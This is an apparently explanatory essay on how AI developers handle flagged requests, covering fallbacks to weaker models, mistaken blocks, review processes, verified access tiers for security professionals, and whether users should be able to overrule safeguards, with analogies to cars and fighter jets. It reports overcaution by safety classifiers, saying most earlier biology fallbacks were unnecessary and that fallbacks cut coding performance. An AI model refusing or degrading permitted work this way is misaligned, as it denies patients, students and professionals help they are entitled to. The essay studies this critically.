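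The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. If the tests reflected ordinary use, roughly 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by the company's own revised standard. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same 85% more narrowly, as a drop in fallbacks on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. On either description, professional biologists gained much less than patients and students, because Anthropic still blocks dual-use research in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

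The 60% drop in cybersecurity interventions came partly from Anthropic loosening its rules. Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still isn't allowed to write code that exploits them. The figure therefore doesn't show how much better the classifier has become at recognising harmless requests.

Fallback is milder than refusal, but the coding test shows that it can still lower performance considerably. Mythos 5, without the safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5, which fell back to Opus in about a fifth of trials, scored 84.3%. It therefore lost 3.7 points of Mythos 5's 5.3-point advantage over Opus, although some of a gap this small could be due to chance.

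### Asking for a review

A user who knows about an override can ask someone to reconsider it. Anthropic's apps have a feedback button for reporting mistaken blocks, and the reports help the company improve its classifiers. This may prevent similar mistakes for later users, but Anthropic doesn't promise a decision on the reported request. The user can still reword the request or accept the answer from Opus.

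Security professionals whom Anthropic has already approved can get an individual review. In an email from September 2026, Anthropic (2026) told one of them that its team would examine a specific block if he submitted the details through a form. This is closer to a real appeal because a person looks at the case. However, users without this approval, who already have less access to the model, also have less access to review.

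A review is more useful the sooner it comes. A security team responding to an attack may need an answer within minutes, and a correct decision a week later would be of little use. A developer can't examine every complaint that fast, but it could review complaints about urgent defensive work first, or have a second, more careful classifier check a disputed block immediately.

Complaints also give a developer a one-sided picture of its mistakes, because honest users report mistaken blocks but attackers don't report the dangerous requests that got through. A developer that loosened its safeguards whenever complaints rose could eventually make them too weak. Developers also need to test their safeguards with harmful requests, as Anthropic says it did before releasing its new biology classifier.

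### Verified access for professionals

Verification lets a developer treat people differently even when their requests look the same. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July. With a working identity check, it could have restricted far fewer people.

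Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers security professionals fewer restrictions, in three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | Two weeks, currently longer |
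| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | None |

Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. An organisation that applies for a higher tier can use a lower one it qualifies for while it waits, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. These rules follow the principle of least restriction fairly well, because more dangerous work requires more checking.

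Verification can also make the remaining blocks more accurate. In the earlier example of 10,000 people asking how to open a lock, a detector flagged about 100 honest users and 10 dishonest ones. If 60 of the honest users proved they were locksmiths and none of the dishonest ones passed the check, about 40 honest users would still be blocked. The dishonest share of blocked users would rise from about one in eleven to one in five.

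Verifying identity is intrusive. Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and most participants must let Anthropic retain their data. A professional who needs the model every day may find this a minor burden, but someone with a single question would probably prefer an answer from Opus. Verification is therefore gentler than blocking everyone only if people who don't want to identify themselves keep a useful alternative. The adults in the Texas age-check case had none, because they had to prove their age to see the site at all.

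It also favours people with formal credentials. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old to get Red Team Access. A talented student can't apply for that tier as an individual. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, although it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can obstruct beneficial research. Strict entry rules are easier to defend for work that could help someone make a biological weapon than for ordinary security research.

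Anthropic still used both approaches in November 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* says that less capable models answer many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology, and that professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards.

### Letting the user overrule

Fable 5's users can turn off automatic switching to a weaker model, but they can't turn off the block on flagged requests. With switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to the weaker model. Users can control how the override happens but can't cancel it, because anyone trying to build a weapon would cancel it too.

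Cars often give drivers more control. Drivers can push past the pedal's resistance in the EU's intelligent speed assistance, or switch the system off until the car next starts.

Between 2004 and 2006, British researchers tested a stronger version that held cars to the speed limit unless the driver overrode it. Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten, who analysed the trials, found that it reduced excessive speeding. But letting drivers override it removed some of the safety benefit, because they tended to do so on the roads where it was probably needed most, and those who did so most were the ones who stood to gain most in safety.

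Letting drivers overrule speed assistance may be right even though speeding endangers other people, because the system can misread a sign and a driver may have to accelerate out of danger. The police can also fine drivers for speeding, so speed assistance is not the only protection. But if an assistant gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, punishment afterwards may come too late for the victims.

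The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014, shows how an override can be both powerful and easy to accept. The computer keeps predicting whether the jet could still clear the ground by rolling upright and pulling up. If the pilot waits until it is almost too late, the system performs the maneuver and then hands back control. Its designers' requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because a system that interfered with normal flying would annoy pilots, who might then switch it off and lose its protection.

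The fighter jet's collision system is a last-resort filter, the type that left drivers feeling less in control in Oh and colleagues' racing study. The difference is probably that it acts much less often. The racing filter intervened for about a fifth of the driving time, whereas a fighter pilot may fly for years without the collision system taking over. The system also waits until an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, so the pilot's failure to do so is evidence that he hasn't seen the ground or has lost consciousness.

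Pilots can overrule the system, and this reduces safety very little because a pilot who has blacked out won't try to. But the drivers who most need speed assistance are the most likely to cancel it. An assistant that limits information about medicines has the same problem. If users can dismiss its warning about overdoses, a nurse will do so to get on with her work, but someone who intends to overdose may dismiss it too.
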